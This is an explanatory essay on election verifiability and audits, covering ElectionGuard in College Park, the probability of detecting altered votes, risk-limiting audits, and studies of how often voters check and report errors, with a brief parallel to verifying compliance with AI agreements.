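# Whether a few independent verifiers are enough for public trust in cryptographic checks

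## What a cryptographic check shows and who has to run it

End-to-end verifiable voting lets voters check that the system recorded their own votes correctly, and lets anyone with the published data check the count, without anyone learning how others voted. It is an example of a cryptographic check, a calculation that an outsider can repeat instead of trusting an official, a company or a machine. Other cryptographic checks can show that nobody has altered or deleted entries in a public log, or that a remote computer runs the software its owner says it does. Most people will never run these checks and instead rely on verifiers, the people or organisations that run them and can report the results. It therefore matters how many verifiers there are, who they are, and which parts of the checking they can do.

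In an ordinary paper election, observers do this work by watching, so the assurance extends only to what they can monitor, as *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026) points out. In *End-to-end verifiability*, a pamphlet for election officials, Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues (2014) start with a cruder system, in which officials post every voter's name and vote on a public board. Voters could check their own entries, and anyone could count the votes. Such an election would be easy to check but would have no secret ballot, and nearly all the machinery of verifiable voting exists to restore that secrecy.

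### An election in College Park

College Park, Maryland, used a system of this kind to elect its mayor and council in November 2023. The city ran ElectionGuard, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft began in 2018, alongside Hart InterCivic ballot scanners, whose count remained the official one. *ElectionGuard in College Park City Elections in 2023* (Quesenbery, Baumeister and colleagues, 2024) reports that 962 of the 1,468 voters came in person. They marked a paper ballot and fed it into a scanner, and its screen showed how it had read their marks. The scanner also encrypted the votes and printed a slip with a confirmation code. Voters pressed a button to cast the ballot and took the slip home so they could look up the code on a public website after the election.

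The code is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the encrypted ballot. Any change to the encrypted ballot would change the fingerprint. The code reveals nothing about the voter's choices, so the voter can safely show it to anyone.

*ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) sets out the arithmetic of the count. For each candidate, the scanner encrypts a 1 (chosen) or a 0 (not chosen). The encryption of a vote v is the pair (gʳ, Kʳ⁺ᵛ), calculated modulo a very large prime, where g and K are public numbers and r is a fresh random number. If a second ballot has vote w and random number s, multiplying the two pairs together adds the exponents and gives (gʳ⁺ˢ, Kʳ⁺ˢ⁺ᵛ⁺ʷ), which is an encryption of v + w. Anyone can therefore multiply all the encrypted votes for a candidate on the public list to get an encryption of that candidate's total, without decrypting any ballot. Trustees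 called guardians, who each hold a share of the secret key, then decrypt the total but not the cast ballots. College Park appointed five guardians, any three of whom could do this.

The public record includes two kinds of zero-knowledge proof alongside these numbers. Such proofs show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each encrypted vote has a proof that it contains a 0 or a 1; without it, a corrupt scanner could encrypt 500 votes for a favoured candidate. The total has a proof that the guardians decrypted it correctly. The guardians' job is to protect ballot secrecy, not to check the count. Three corrupt guardians could read individual ballots, but even if every guardian conspired with the election administrator, they could not forge the proofs.

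### Which checks need the voter

A vote can go wrong at three points, and each has a named check. *Cast as intended* means the encrypted vote contains the voter's choice. *Recorded as cast* means that encrypted vote appears unaltered on the public list. *Tallied as recorded* means the announced totals follow from the list.

Only the voter knows what the voter intended, but the voter cannot read an encrypted ballot. The usual solution is to let voters challenge ballots. The scanner prints the code, which fixes the encrypted contents, before the voter chooses whether to cast the ballot or challenge it. Officials open a challenged ballot and publish its contents, which the voter can compare with the choices on the paper. The challenged ballot is not counted, and the voter starts again with a new one. The test still provides evidence about the other ballots, because cheating software cannot predict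 which ones voters will challenge. In most designs, nobody can run this test on the voter's behalf or after the vote. One exception is when officials print encrypted ballots in advance, because anyone can then open a spare one and check whether it is in order.

To check that a vote was recorded as cast, someone has to find the code from the voter's slip on the online list and recalculate it from the encrypted ballot. A party, a newspaper or a neighbour can use the slip to do the first step. Few voters could do the second, and in College Park nobody could do it fully. ElectionGuard (2023) concedes on its own page about the election that two parts of the test of confirmation codes did not work in the version the city used, and neither did the test that ballots stayed within the permitted number of votes. The team had frozen the software to meet its deadline. Voters who found their code online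 still had to take part of the link between the code and the counted vote on trust.

Checking the tally takes only one competent outsider with the published data, who needs neither permission nor the involvement of any voters. According to the 2014 pamphlet, if verifiers disagree, even one can overturn a tally, provided it offers specific evidence of an error that others can confirm. But the need for competence is a real restriction. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) reports that implementations of these schemes often turn out to be impossible to verify without specialised software.

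*RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (Crimmins, Rhea and Halderman, 2021) gives the standard names for this difference. A check is universal if any observer can make it alone for the whole election, and individual if voters can make it only for their own ballots. Detecting ballot-box stuffing requires another universal check, in which someone compares the published ballots with the official list of people who voted.

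College Park's voters and outside experts used these opportunities very unevenly.

| Stage | Who can check | Who did in College Park |
|---|---|---|
| Cast as intended | The voter, at the scanner | About 4 voters challenged a ballot |
| Recorded as cast | The voter, or anyone with the voter's code | 52 look-ups by QR code and another 100 to 400 typed in by hand |
| Tallied as recorded | Anyone with the published data and suitable software | One outside organisation, MITRE |

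The voters who used the mail, about a third of the total, received no code and could make neither of the individual checks.

### From a check to public trust

An election can be verifiable by design without anyone having verified it. As the pamphlet puts it, "A verifiable election that nobody bothers to verify does not produce any meaningful evidence." Kiniry and Zimmerman, in *An open engine for checking ballots*, acknowledge the same limit in VoteSecure, their toolkit for remote voting, whose voter checks are voluntary and protect only if voters perform them. A verifiable design also does not guarantee a result. Schneier, in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, recounts how the International Association for Cryptologic Research annulled an election on the verifiable system Helios because one of three trustees lost his key and the design required all three.

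When MITRE, an American research organisation, ran its verifier on College Park's count on election night, the check failed. The team traced the failure to a hash that the verifier and the election software calculated differently. The election software was frozen, so the team changed the verifier, and the count passed. The explanation is plausible, and anyone can download the record and the verifier and repeat the run. Still, a suspicious onlooker that evening would have seen the count pass only after the team changed the verifier.

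*Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) lists what has to happen before a verifiable election is actually verified. In essence, someone has to check, notice an error and report it, then other people have to believe the report, and then officials have to act. The paper adds that researchers had done little work on the human side of this process.

Voters don't automatically notice errors, but they do catch them in things they know by heart. On the first day of early voting in College Park, voters spotted wrong zip codes on the check-in screens. They were much less clear about the challenge. In a later survey, 13% of voters said they had made one, though only about four people had. Quesenbery and colleagues think the others were remembering the scanner's review screen. On reporting problems, one voter asked the interviewers what people should do if they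 found that their ballot had not counted, and whether anyone had thought that through.

Whether others believe a report of an error depends heavily on the stage at which the error arose. Anyone who finds an error in the tally can show it to others, because the tally is arithmetic. A voter who reports a missing ballot has to prove that their receipt is genuine. Some systems print a digital signature on each receipt for this purpose, but corrupt software could print invalid signatures only on the receipts for ballots it will later drop, so voters would have to test the signature before leaving the polling place. If a machine encrypts a vote wrongly, the voter may have no evidence except their own account of how they voted.

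A procedure that lets a third party settle such disputes is called dispute resolution. Twenty-one computer scientists argue in *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026), published by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (Princeton CITP), that verifiable internet voting has no such procedure that works. Officials cannot cancel an election just because a few voters allege, without proof, that the software cheated, since people could then easily wreck an election with false allegations.

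Paper ballots make a discrepancy easier to resolve because officials can recount them by hand, which they could not do with electronic records alone. When Fulton, Wisconsin, tried ElectionGuard in 2020, a hand count of the 398 ballots differed from the encrypted tally by one vote. A second hand count found a ballot in the wrong pile, and the two totals then matched.

### Three numbers, and two senses of trust

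"Enough" checking can refer to the number of items tested, such as ballots opened in challenges, the number of people who tested them, or the number of organisations that are independent of one another, so that one fault or one threat would not mislead or silence them all. These numbers can differ widely, since one auditor can test a thousand ballots. Having many testers also doesn't make them independent. If a thousand voters each test one ballot with the same faulty app, they can all miss the same error, which is called a common-cause failure.

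College Park's website logged look-ups but could not count the people who made them. ElectionGuard's designers say its site links to six independent verifier programs, but the accounts of College Park name only one organisation, MITRE, that ran a verifier. MITRE wrote its own, but worked from a specification it had published jointly with the ElectionGuard partners, *Requirements for ElectionGuard version 1.91 Verifiers* (Liskov and Wilhelm, 2023), which was amended three days after the vote. A mistake in a shared specification could end up in both the software and the verifier, and so go undetected.

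People also don't always trust a result that deserves trust, or distrust one that doesn't. Bernhard and colleagues open their list of requirements with a motto from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, "Trustworthiness before trust". In College Park the two were only loosely connected. The Center for Civic Design (2024) surveyed about 230 residents and found that 49% felt more confident because of ElectionGuard, while 36% felt no change. Yet almost nobody had challenged a ballot, and the feature that voters praised most in interviews was the review screen, which displays the ballot as the scanner reports it and involves no cryptography. The respondents were volunteers and mostly keen voters, so people who already suspect fraud may react differently. One man interviewed at the polls, who was used to transparent ballot boxes in France, called the system a "false sense of security".

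### The counterpart in AI

Rules on artificial intelligence raise the same questions about different records. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider how one state might check another's compliance. It would want to know that a data centre's records account for all the use of its AI chips, that the model now running is the one the operator declared (the chip can sign a statement about its software, called attestation), and that reported test results belong to that model. It would also want to rule out hidden data centres. Many of the tools for this do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an operator could probably fake a low-detail register of chip use, because nobody re-runs the work it describes. The largest difference from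 an election is that most outsiders could not run the checks themselves. ElectionGuard's record is public, but companies and states want to keep models, data and code confidential, so a few approved checkers would have to stand in for the public.

### Four positions

In a 2014 pamphlet, Benaloh and colleagues argue that a "tiny fraction" of voters can expose any substantial fraud, as long as nobody can predict who will check.

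The Princeton CITP statement, however, predicts that only a tiny fraction of voters will take the extra steps needed to check, and it concludes that the checks are largely ineffective.

Another view is that a few specialists can check for everyone. In the ElectionGuard paper, Benaloh and colleagues would let voters choose one or more verifiers to trust, and anyone who trusts none of them can write a new one.

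In a judgment on voting machines, the German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) required that every citizen be able to verify the central steps of an election without special technical knowledge. It held that neither expert testing nor published source code can make up for the loss of that ability.

The sampling argument and the reply to it come partly from the same people. Ronald Rivest, Philip Stark, Vanessa Teague and Poorvi Vora, four of the pamphlet's six authors, also signed the Princeton statement twelve years later. The statement concerns only internet voting, whose risks the pamphlet had already called very substantial, so signing it was less of a reversal than it may seem. Much of the disagreement is about whether the few people who catch an error can prove it to anyone else.

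## The case that a small random sample is enough

Benaloh and colleagues' claim that a tiny fraction of voters can expose any substantial fraud rests on a short calculation. Suppose every voter has the same chance, p, of checking a receipt, and a cheat alters one vote without knowing who will check. The alteration escapes notice with probability 1 − p. If the cheat alters a second vote, both escape only when neither voter checks, and the chance of that is (1 − p) × (1 − p). Each further altered vote multiplies the chance of escape by 1 − p again. With k altered votes, the chance that all of them escape is (1 − p)ᵏ. The detection probability, the chance that at least one check exposes the cheating, is therefore

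1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If 10% of votes are checked at random, the check has a 90% chance of missing a single altered vote, but less than a 5% chance of missing all of 29 altered votes. The table shows how many votes a cheat can alter before the chance of detection reaches a given level.

| Checking rate | Altered votes for 50% detection | For 95% detection | For 99% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 459 |
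| 5% | 14 | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 | 44 |

For 95% detection, dividing 3 by the checking rate gives nearly the right answer.

### Why the size of the electorate hardly matters

The formula does not depend on the number of voters. It is an approximation, because real checkers come from a finite list, but the correction is small and lowers the chance that cheating goes undetected. If 100 of a town's 10,000 voters check, the probability that 299 altered votes all go undetected is 4.7%. For the same number of altered votes, the probability is 5.0% if a million of a country's 100 million voters check.

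The argument gets stronger if one fixes the number of checks instead of the rate. To overturn a lead of 2 percentage points, a cheat has to switch at least 1% of the votes, since each switch takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the rival. If 1% are switched, a random check has a 99% chance of landing on an untouched vote, and the chance that 299 random checks all miss the switched votes is 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. This holds for a city of 100,000 voters and for a country of 100 million, where 299 people are 0.0003% of the electorate. Opinion pollsters rely on the same fact when they survey a thousand people to describe a nation.

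### Two elections

In November 2014 the Australian state of Victoria offered a verifiable voting system called vVote to blind voters, some other groups who have difficulty with paper ballots, and anyone voting from London. *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (Burton, Culnane and Schneider, 2018) reports that 1,121 people used it. Each voter took home a receipt with their preference numbers but not the candidates' names, and could look it up on the electoral commission's website. About 150 voters (13.4%) did.

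The closest race in the state was in the Prahran district, where the winner led by 41 votes. A cheat would have had to switch at least 21 votes to change the result. Each switched vote had an 86.6% chance of going unchecked, so the chance that all 21 went unchecked was 0.866²¹, or about 5%. No voter complained of an altered or missing vote.

The 95% figure assumes that voters in Prahran looked up their receipts as often as everyone else. It may also be too cautious, because the 1,121 votes averaged only about 13 for each of the state's 88 districts, and Prahran may not have had 21 electronic votes to switch. The calculation covers only whether the system recorded votes as cast. The look-ups provide no evidence that the printed order of a candidate list matched the encrypted one. Voters could check that by asking officials to open a list, but the commission didn't tell them they could because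 it feared confusing them.

The other case is hypothetical but uses the real margin from Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, which Al Franken won by 225 votes out of 2,887,337. Moher, Clark and Essex (2014), in *Diffusion of Voter Responsibility*, suppose that the state had used receipts and someone had switched the 113 votes needed to change the winner. They take a checking rate of 7.5% from their online experiment. The chance that none of the 113 is checked is 0.925¹¹³, about 1 in 6,700, so the detection probability is 99.99%. This assumes that everyone who finds a wrong receipt reports it; at the reporting rate in their experiment, the detection probability falls below 50%.

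In Minnesota's close race, a checking rate of 2.6% would have been enough for 95% detection, but 2.6% of the state's voters is still about 75,000 people.

### Small and very close contests

A cheat who needs to alter only a few votes has a good chance of escaping detection. If the winner leads by 10 votes, switching 6 changes the result. If 10% of voters check, the chance of detecting the switch is only 47%. Raising that chance to 95% would require 39% of voters to check, whatever the size of the electorate. That is about 390 people in a village of 1,000 and nearly 1.2 million in a state of 3 million.

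Small contests have this problem even when they are not especially close. A 2-point lead among 1,000 voters is 20 votes, and a cheat can overturn it by switching 11. If 5% of voters check, the cheat will more likely than not go undetected. With the same lead and checking rate in a city of 100,000, the cheat has to switch 1,001 votes and is almost certain to be caught, so voter checking protects a national result far better than a council seat.

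### When auditors draw the sample

Election officials can draw a random sample themselves if there are paper ballots. According to MIT Election Lab's *Post-election audits*, all 50 American states and Washington, D.C., carry out some kind of audit after elections. The most rigorous kind is the risk-limiting audit, a hand check of randomly drawn paper ballots that caps the chance of confirming a wrong outcome at a level called the risk limit. Texas officials say sixteen states use this method.

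Bernhard and colleagues define an audit with a 5% risk limit as one that has at least a 95% chance of correcting the result if the announced winner is wrong, and that never overturns a correct result. An official could meet this definition by rolling a 20-sided die and counting every ballot by hand unless it showed a 1. Practical methods are designed to give the same guarantee with far less counting when the announced result is right.

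Ballot-comparison audits, which compare individual paper ballots with the machine's record of them, need the fewest ballots of any method. *Auditing Indian Elections* (Mohanty, Akinyokun and colleagues, 2019) sets out the procedure, which is outlined below.

1. Officials set the risk limit in advance, preferably in law, so that nobody can relax it for a particular race.
2. They draw up a ballot manifest, a list of the batches of paper and the number of ballots in each, and confirm that the paper is complete.
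3. They commit to the machine's reading of every ballot and check that these readings produce the announced winner.
4. They choose ballots at random, often by rolling dice in public to start a random-number generator.
5. They fetch each chosen ballot, read it by eye and compare it with the machine's reading.
6. They stop if the evidence for the announced winner is strong enough. Otherwise they draw more ballots, if necessary until they have counted them all, and the full hand count then replaces the announced result.

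Mohanty and colleagues use a stopping rule that Lindeman and Stark simplified in 2012. When the sample contains no errors, auditors can stop after

n = 2γ × ln(1/α) ÷ m

ballots. Here α is the risk limit and m is the margin, the winner's lead divided by all the ballots in the pile, including blank ones. The constant γ is a small allowance for errors, which Lindeman and Stark suggest setting at 1.03905. At a 5% risk limit, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the sample size is about 6.2 divided by the margin. A 2% margin needs some 311 ballots.

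That is close to the 299 checks in the earlier example because the reasoning is the same. If a 2% lead is false, the machine must have made the most damaging error, recording a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, on at least 1% of the ballots. The extra dozen ballots come from γ, an allowance that lets the auditors respond to one ballot with this error by examining about 341 more, instead of counting every ballot by hand. A milder error, such as a blank ballot that the machine counted for the winner, adds about 68.

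### What different audits cost

Many voting machines do not keep records that officials can match to individual ballots. Auditors can then use ballot polling, in which they draw ballots and check whether the announced winner is ahead in the sample. Mohanty and colleagues describe a race in which Priya has 50,000 votes, Shyam 30,000 and Ramith 20,000. To compare Priya with Shyam, auditors start with 1. Priya has 62.5% of the two candidates' combined votes, so they multiply by 1.25 for each Priya ballot they draw and by 0.75 for each Shyam ballot. They do a similar calculation for Priya and Ramith, and stop when both numbers reach 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk limit. They need at least 14 ballots, and 123 on average.

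Halving the margin doubles the sample needed for a comparison audit but quadruples it for a polling audit. At a 2% margin between two candidates, a polling audit needs about 15,000 ballots on average, while a comparison audit needs 311.

A third method compares hand counts of whole batches with the machine's totals for those batches, which can take a lot of work. *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026) cites estimates that, at a 1% margin, Connecticut would need to check over 500,000 ballots by batches but only around 1,200 one by one. The formula gives 623, so the second estimate presumably allows for errors. Stark (2023) calculates that about 70 ballots could confirm a statewide contest in California, compared with about 26,700 by batches. Georgia's batch audit in 2022 covered more than 231,000 ballot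 cards, while Stark's method would have required about 1,300. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that Georgia hand-counted over a million ballots across 20 contests in November 2026, with a 99.98% match. The number of ballots officials count depends heavily on what records the machines keep, so it is a poor guide to how much an audit proves.

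Examining the sample is also only part of the work. An error in the manifest about as large as the margin can invalidate the audit, so officials may have to handle every ballot to make the manifest accurate. In Fuller and colleagues' model, this takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose that officials instead estimate batch sizes, for instance by weighing the paper, use those estimates to catch large errors in the machine's figures, and then count a random sample of batches exactly. They estimate from their model that this would make a comparison audit about 438 times faster for California at a 3% margin.

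Small and close contests are hard for auditors too. In *More Style, Less Work*, Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2021) consider a county with 10,000 ballots. To audit a countywide race with a 10% margin, auditors need to sample 64 ballots. For a town race that has the same margin but appears on only a tenth of the ballots, they need 721, because nine in ten draws land on a ballot without that race. If officials know which ballots include the town race, they can audit both races with about 122 ballots.

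Knowing where to look doesn't help with a near-tie. According to *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016), auditors of the very close 2016 Senate count in Tasmania would have needed to check roughly 16,000 ballots at a 5% risk limit, even if they tested only whether the last two candidates should swap places and found no errors. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) describes a small, close vote on a local measure in Marin County in 2008, where auditors drew 12 of 16 batches and could still only limit the risk to 25%. If a sample is inconclusive, auditors can count every ballot, which in a small contest may be less work than sampling. Officials don't have the same option with receipts, because they can't make more voters check them.

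### Dice in Texas

Texas began its first mandatory statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, as Radcliffe (2026) reports in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*. Officials rolled 20 ten-sided dice to select the ballots. The audit included the Senate race, which James Talarico had won by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. A ballot-comparison audit at that margin would need only about 52 ballots from the entire state if it found no errors.

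Joe Oltmann, a conservative activist who has promoted disputed claims about the 2020 election, responded, "A dice roll is not an audit." He wanted a hand count of the whole race and the publication of all chain-of-custody records, which show who held the ballots and when. Former CBS correspondent Lara Logan called the audit "worse than useless" because it checks only a fraction of the votes.

A sample can be enough even if it is a small fraction of the ballots. With a 12-point margin, a wrong result would mean that about 6% of the ballots differed from the machine's count, and a few dozen random draws would very probably find one of them. Using dice to choose the ballots keeps everyone, including the officials, from knowing in advance which ones will be checked.

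The demand for custody records is much more reasonable. A hand check can only show what is on the paper. Nolan, Vazirinejad and colleagues point out in *Peel and Vote* that the statistics become meaningless if someone has added, removed or altered ballots in storage, and that voters have no way to check this. Mohanty and colleagues call a risk-limiting audit of an unreliable paper trail "security theater". They want officials to do a separate compliance audit first to confirm that the ballots are complete and intact. A full hand count would need the same assurance, because counting every ballot in a tampered box also gives the wrong answer.

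### Deterrence

Random checks can also deter cheating. Suppose a cheat gains G if the fraud succeeds and loses L if someone exposes it, which happens with probability d. Cheating has a positive expected gain only if (1 − d) × G is greater than d × L. The gain therefore has to be larger than the loss when the detection probability is 50%, and more than 19 times the loss when it is 95%. Inspectors who test a random sample of AI chips would be relying on the same calculation.

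A risk limit holds even against a cheat who knows exactly how the auditors will proceed, as long as the cheat cannot predict which ballots they will draw. Officials can therefore announce the audit well in advance, and they should, because an audit deters only cheats who expect it. Someone who tampers with voting machines before or during the election also doesn't yet know how many votes they need to change, and changing extra votes to be safe raises the chance of detection.

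Deterrence works less well on attackers with little to lose. A foreign intelligence service may be beyond the reach of the courts, and if its aim is to discredit the election, exposure may even help it. A risk-limiting audit is still useful against such an attacker because it can correct the result.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The figures in the table hold only if the cheater cannot predict the sample and if every step that Bernhard and colleagues list happens, from noticing an error to official action. Moher and colleagues observe that designers of verifiable voting systems have usually assumed, without saying so, that people will do their part in this process.

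Rolling dice in public makes an auditor's sample unpredictable, but voters decide for themselves whether to check, and a cheat may be able to guess who won't. In College Park, mailed votes came without codes, so someone who altered only those votes would have faced no individual checks, however high the average checking rate was. An auditor's sample can also have no chance of including some records. Some scanners print an identifying number on each ballot, and Fuller and colleagues propose that auditors pick a random paper ballot, read its number and look up the machine's record. A corrupt scanner could print the same number on several ballots and create false records under numbers that appear on no ballot. Drawing ballots would never lead auditors to those records, so the proposed audit also tests for repeated numbers.

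The effective checking rate falls when voters who check miss an error or don't report it. Suppose 10% of voters check, half of the checkers whose votes were altered notice the error, and half of those who notice report it. The effective rate is then 2.5%, and a cheat can alter 119 votes instead of 29 before the chance of detection reaches 95%.

Disbelief can be an even bigger problem, because the formula counts a single report as success. Officials may reasonably attribute one or two complaints to voters' mistakes. If 10% of voters check and a cheat alters 29 votes, the chance of at least one accurate report is 95%, but the chance of five or more is only 16%. A system that relies on voters' word needs a pattern of complaints, which takes far more checking than the single report needed when receipts prove the error.

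A risk-limiting audit follows rules set in advance. If the sample doesn't sufficiently support the reported result, auditors keep drawing ballots, up to a full hand count, which replaces the result if it was wrong. Voters who find errors in their receipts have to persuade officials to act, and without a reliable paper trail the only remedy may be a new election. Bernhard and colleagues recommend combining voter checks with risk-limiting audits, partly in case too few voters take part.

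## What voters do when checking is left to them

The Princeton CITP statement predicts that only a tiny fraction of voters will check their votes. In real elections, the share who checked has ranged from 3% to 54%.

| Election | Year | Share who checked |
|---|---|---|
| University of Ottawa, Canada | 2007 | 54% |
| University of Louvain, Belgium | 2009 | 30% |
| Takoma Park, Maryland | 2009 | 4% |
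| Victoria, Australia | 2014 | 13.4% |
| A sample of 747 people using one verifiable system | 2017 or earlier | 3.1% |
| Estonia, European Parliament election | 2024 | Nearly 10% |

Moher and colleagues collected the figures for Ottawa, Louvain and Takoma Park, which count the receipts that someone looked up. Kiayias, Zacharias and Zhang cite the sample of 747, of whom 23 checked, in *Ceremonies for End-to-End Verifiable Elections*. The Estonian figure comes from *I-voting* by RIA, the state agency that manages the country's election information systems. RIA describes the 2024 rate as the highest so far. The rate was about 3.4% in 2013, when Estonia first tried the check.

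Both of the high rates come from universities. In the public elections, checking stayed below 14%.

Estonia's check covers more than a receipt look-up does. According to valimised.ee's *Checking of an i-vote*, people who vote on a computer can use a phone app to check whether their vote reached the central server and contains their choice. They have to install the app before voting and can check up to three times within 30 minutes. InternetUA's *На парламентських виборах в Естонії можна буде проголосувати й зі смартфона* (2026) reports that the time limit will be 15 minutes for the 2027 parliamentary election. A check made that early cannot cover anything that happens to the vote later. More than 270,800 people voted online in the October 2025 local elections, according to RIA's *Situation in cyberspace* (2025). At the 2024 checking rate, about 27,000 of them would have checked their votes.

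Random checks can still catch cheating when few voters check. Even if only 3.1% do, a cheat who alters 96 votes at random has a 95% chance of altering at least one that gets checked. Checking is again less effective in small electorates. Kiayias and colleagues measured how often members of the International Association for Cryptologic Research checked their votes when they elected directors on Helios. In an election with about 500 voters, a cheat could overturn more than 3% of the votes, or about 15, with a 25% chance of escaping detection. Some directors had won by so few votes that this could have changed the result. Even in the study's simulations of relatively well-trained voters, confidence in the result was rather low.

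These estimates also assume that people report the errors they find.

### A vote for charity

Moher and colleagues used an online vote to test what voters do when checking is optional. They paid 755 people less than a dollar each to answer questions about charitable giving, and let them vote on which of five charities should receive $50. Voters received a confirmation code and advice to check it because some web browsers had caused problems.

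The researchers then announced a false winner, the Church of Scientology, which only 1.1% of participants had chosen. They also showed a wrong code to everyone who looked theirs up, with a link for reporting errors just below it.

About a third of the participants had not left an email address, and 484 people received an email with a link to the result. Of these, 77 opened the link and 57 of them checked their codes. Only four people reported the error. This means 7.5% of all voters checked their codes and 0.5% reported the error.

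In the Minnesota Senate example, where a cheat switches 113 votes, this difference lowers the probability of detection from 99.99% to 43.25%. The cheat would have to alter about 600 votes, instead of 39, before the chance of at least one report reached 95%.

With only four reports, the true share of checkers who would report an error could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 17%, which would put the detection probability in Minnesota between about 15% and 77%. People may also take more care over a vote for senator than over a $50 donation. But checking and reporting were easier in the study than in many real elections, since participants got a link by email and could complain on a web form.

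The experiment also can't show how many of the other 53 people noticed the error. To notice it, they had to compare the code on the screen with the one in their email, and these codes are meaningless to the people reading them.

### Reading a printed ballot

A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen computer that prints a voter's choices on paper, which the voter then feeds into a scanner. The printed names are easier to check than codes. If corrupt software prints the wrong name, the voter has to catch the error, because a risk-limiting audit treats the paper as correct and cannot detect it.

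In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues measured how often voters notice errors on their printed ballots. In 2019 they set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They modified voting machines bought on eBay so that every printed ballot had an error in one of its 13 contests. The 241 participants believed they were trying out a new type of voting machine.

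Of these participants, 91 voted without any special prompt. About 40% of them looked at their printed ballot for at least two seconds, and six of the 91 (6.6%) told a poll worker that something was wrong. The other 150 participants received one of six prompts.

| Prompt | People | Looked at the ballot | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
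| A spoken reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| At the scanner, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| At the scanner, a question about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the reminder at the scanner | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, plus the question at the scanner | 21 | 95% | 86% |

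The sign did not help, and 11 of the 30 people in that group never noticed it. A reminder at check-in came too early to make a clear difference. Prompts at the scanner worked better because voters had the paper in their hands by then. But the groups were small, and only combining a list with a question raised reporting by a statistically significant amount.

The reminder that the paper was the official record raised the share of people who looked at it from 40% to 92%, but with or without it, there was only about one report for every six people who looked. Many voters seem to have trusted the touchscreen instead. When a poll worker asked whether they had reviewed the printout, one participant answered, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right."

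The lists seem to have helped most, since they gave people something to compare the ballot with. But the researchers had chosen the names at random, so participants may have taken extra care because they were following instructions and didn't know the candidates. Lists that voters wrote themselves might work less well.

In *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020) measured separately how many voters looked at their printed ballots and how many of those noticed changed votes. They gave all 108 participants in a mock election in Houston a list of candidates, and changed between one vote and 40% of the votes on each printed ballot. Only 25 people looked at the printout, but 19 of them (76%) spotted a change. Reminders on the screen and from the experimenter raised the share who looked from 2% to 44%. People were also more likely to look at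 a ballot with 5 contests (33%) than at one with 40 (14%).

Kortum and colleagues conclude that people can find errors and mostly need encouragement to look. The claim that people can find errors is convincing for voters who have a list, but the Ann Arbor results suggest that voters who rely on memory do much worse, even when they look.

*Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) cites observations at a Tennessee polling place in 2018. Half the voters did not look at their printed ballots, despite instructions to do so, and the rest looked for an average of four seconds at ballots with at least 18 choices. In *On the security of ballot marking devices*, Wallach (2019) objects that this was not a controlled study and cannot give a reliable checking rate. He points to experiments in which between a third and a half of participants noticed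 that a voting machine's summary screen showed the wrong choices.

### Why people may not report an error

In Ann Arbor, most people who noticed the error reported it. Among those who had no prompt, seven described it correctly in an exit survey, and six told a poll worker. They had a good reason to report it, because a voter who complains before casting a ballot can get a new one.

Someone who finds a wrong code after an election has less to gain personally. Moher and colleagues suggest two reasons such a person might stay silent. One is a lack of knowledge, since voters who don't understand the system may blame themselves. In Ann Arbor, five of the 44 people who wrote in the survey that their ballot had changed thought it could have been their own mistake. Three participants also worried they would not know what to do about a wrong printout in a real election.

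The other possible reason is the bystander effect, in which people who witness a crime are less likely to call the police if many others have seen it too. Game theorists study a simple version called the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose N people see an error and one report is enough to expose the fraud. Each person gains b if the fraud is exposed, and anyone who reports it loses c, which is less than b. Everyone wants the fraud exposed but would rather someone else report it.

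If everyone behaves alike, each person stays silent with some probability q. In equilibrium, q makes reporting and silence equally attractive. A person who reports gets b − c. A person who stays silent gets b unless the other N − 1 people also stay silent, so silence is worth b × (1 − qᴺ⁻¹) on average. Setting the two equal gives

qᴺ⁻¹ = c/b

The chance that nobody reports is qᴺ, which equals q × c/b. As N grows, q rises towards 1, so this chance rises towards c/b. The table shows this chance when the burden of reporting (c) is a tenth of the value of exposure (b).

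| People who see the error | Chance that a given person reports | Chance that nobody reports | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.3% | 9.8% | 2.3 |

Extra witnesses therefore make it more likely that no one will report the error, but only up to a limit, which is low if reporting is easy. More worrying, the last column shows that the average number of reports stays at about two however many people see the error. Two reports are enough if one can prove the fraud, but not if officials will act only on hundreds of complaints.

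The model assumes that people know how many others have seen the error, but nobody in the charity vote knew this. Moher and colleagues did not test whether people failed to report the error because they blamed themselves or because they left reporting to others. Clearer information would help the first group, while the second may need a reminder that their own reports matter.

### How a cheat can avoid the people who check

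A good average checking rate may not help if a cheat can tell who is unlikely to check. Suppose 19% of voters check in one half of the electorate and 1% in the other, for an average of 10%. A cheat who alters 29 votes at random has a 95% chance of being caught. If all 29 are in the second half, the chance falls to 25%.

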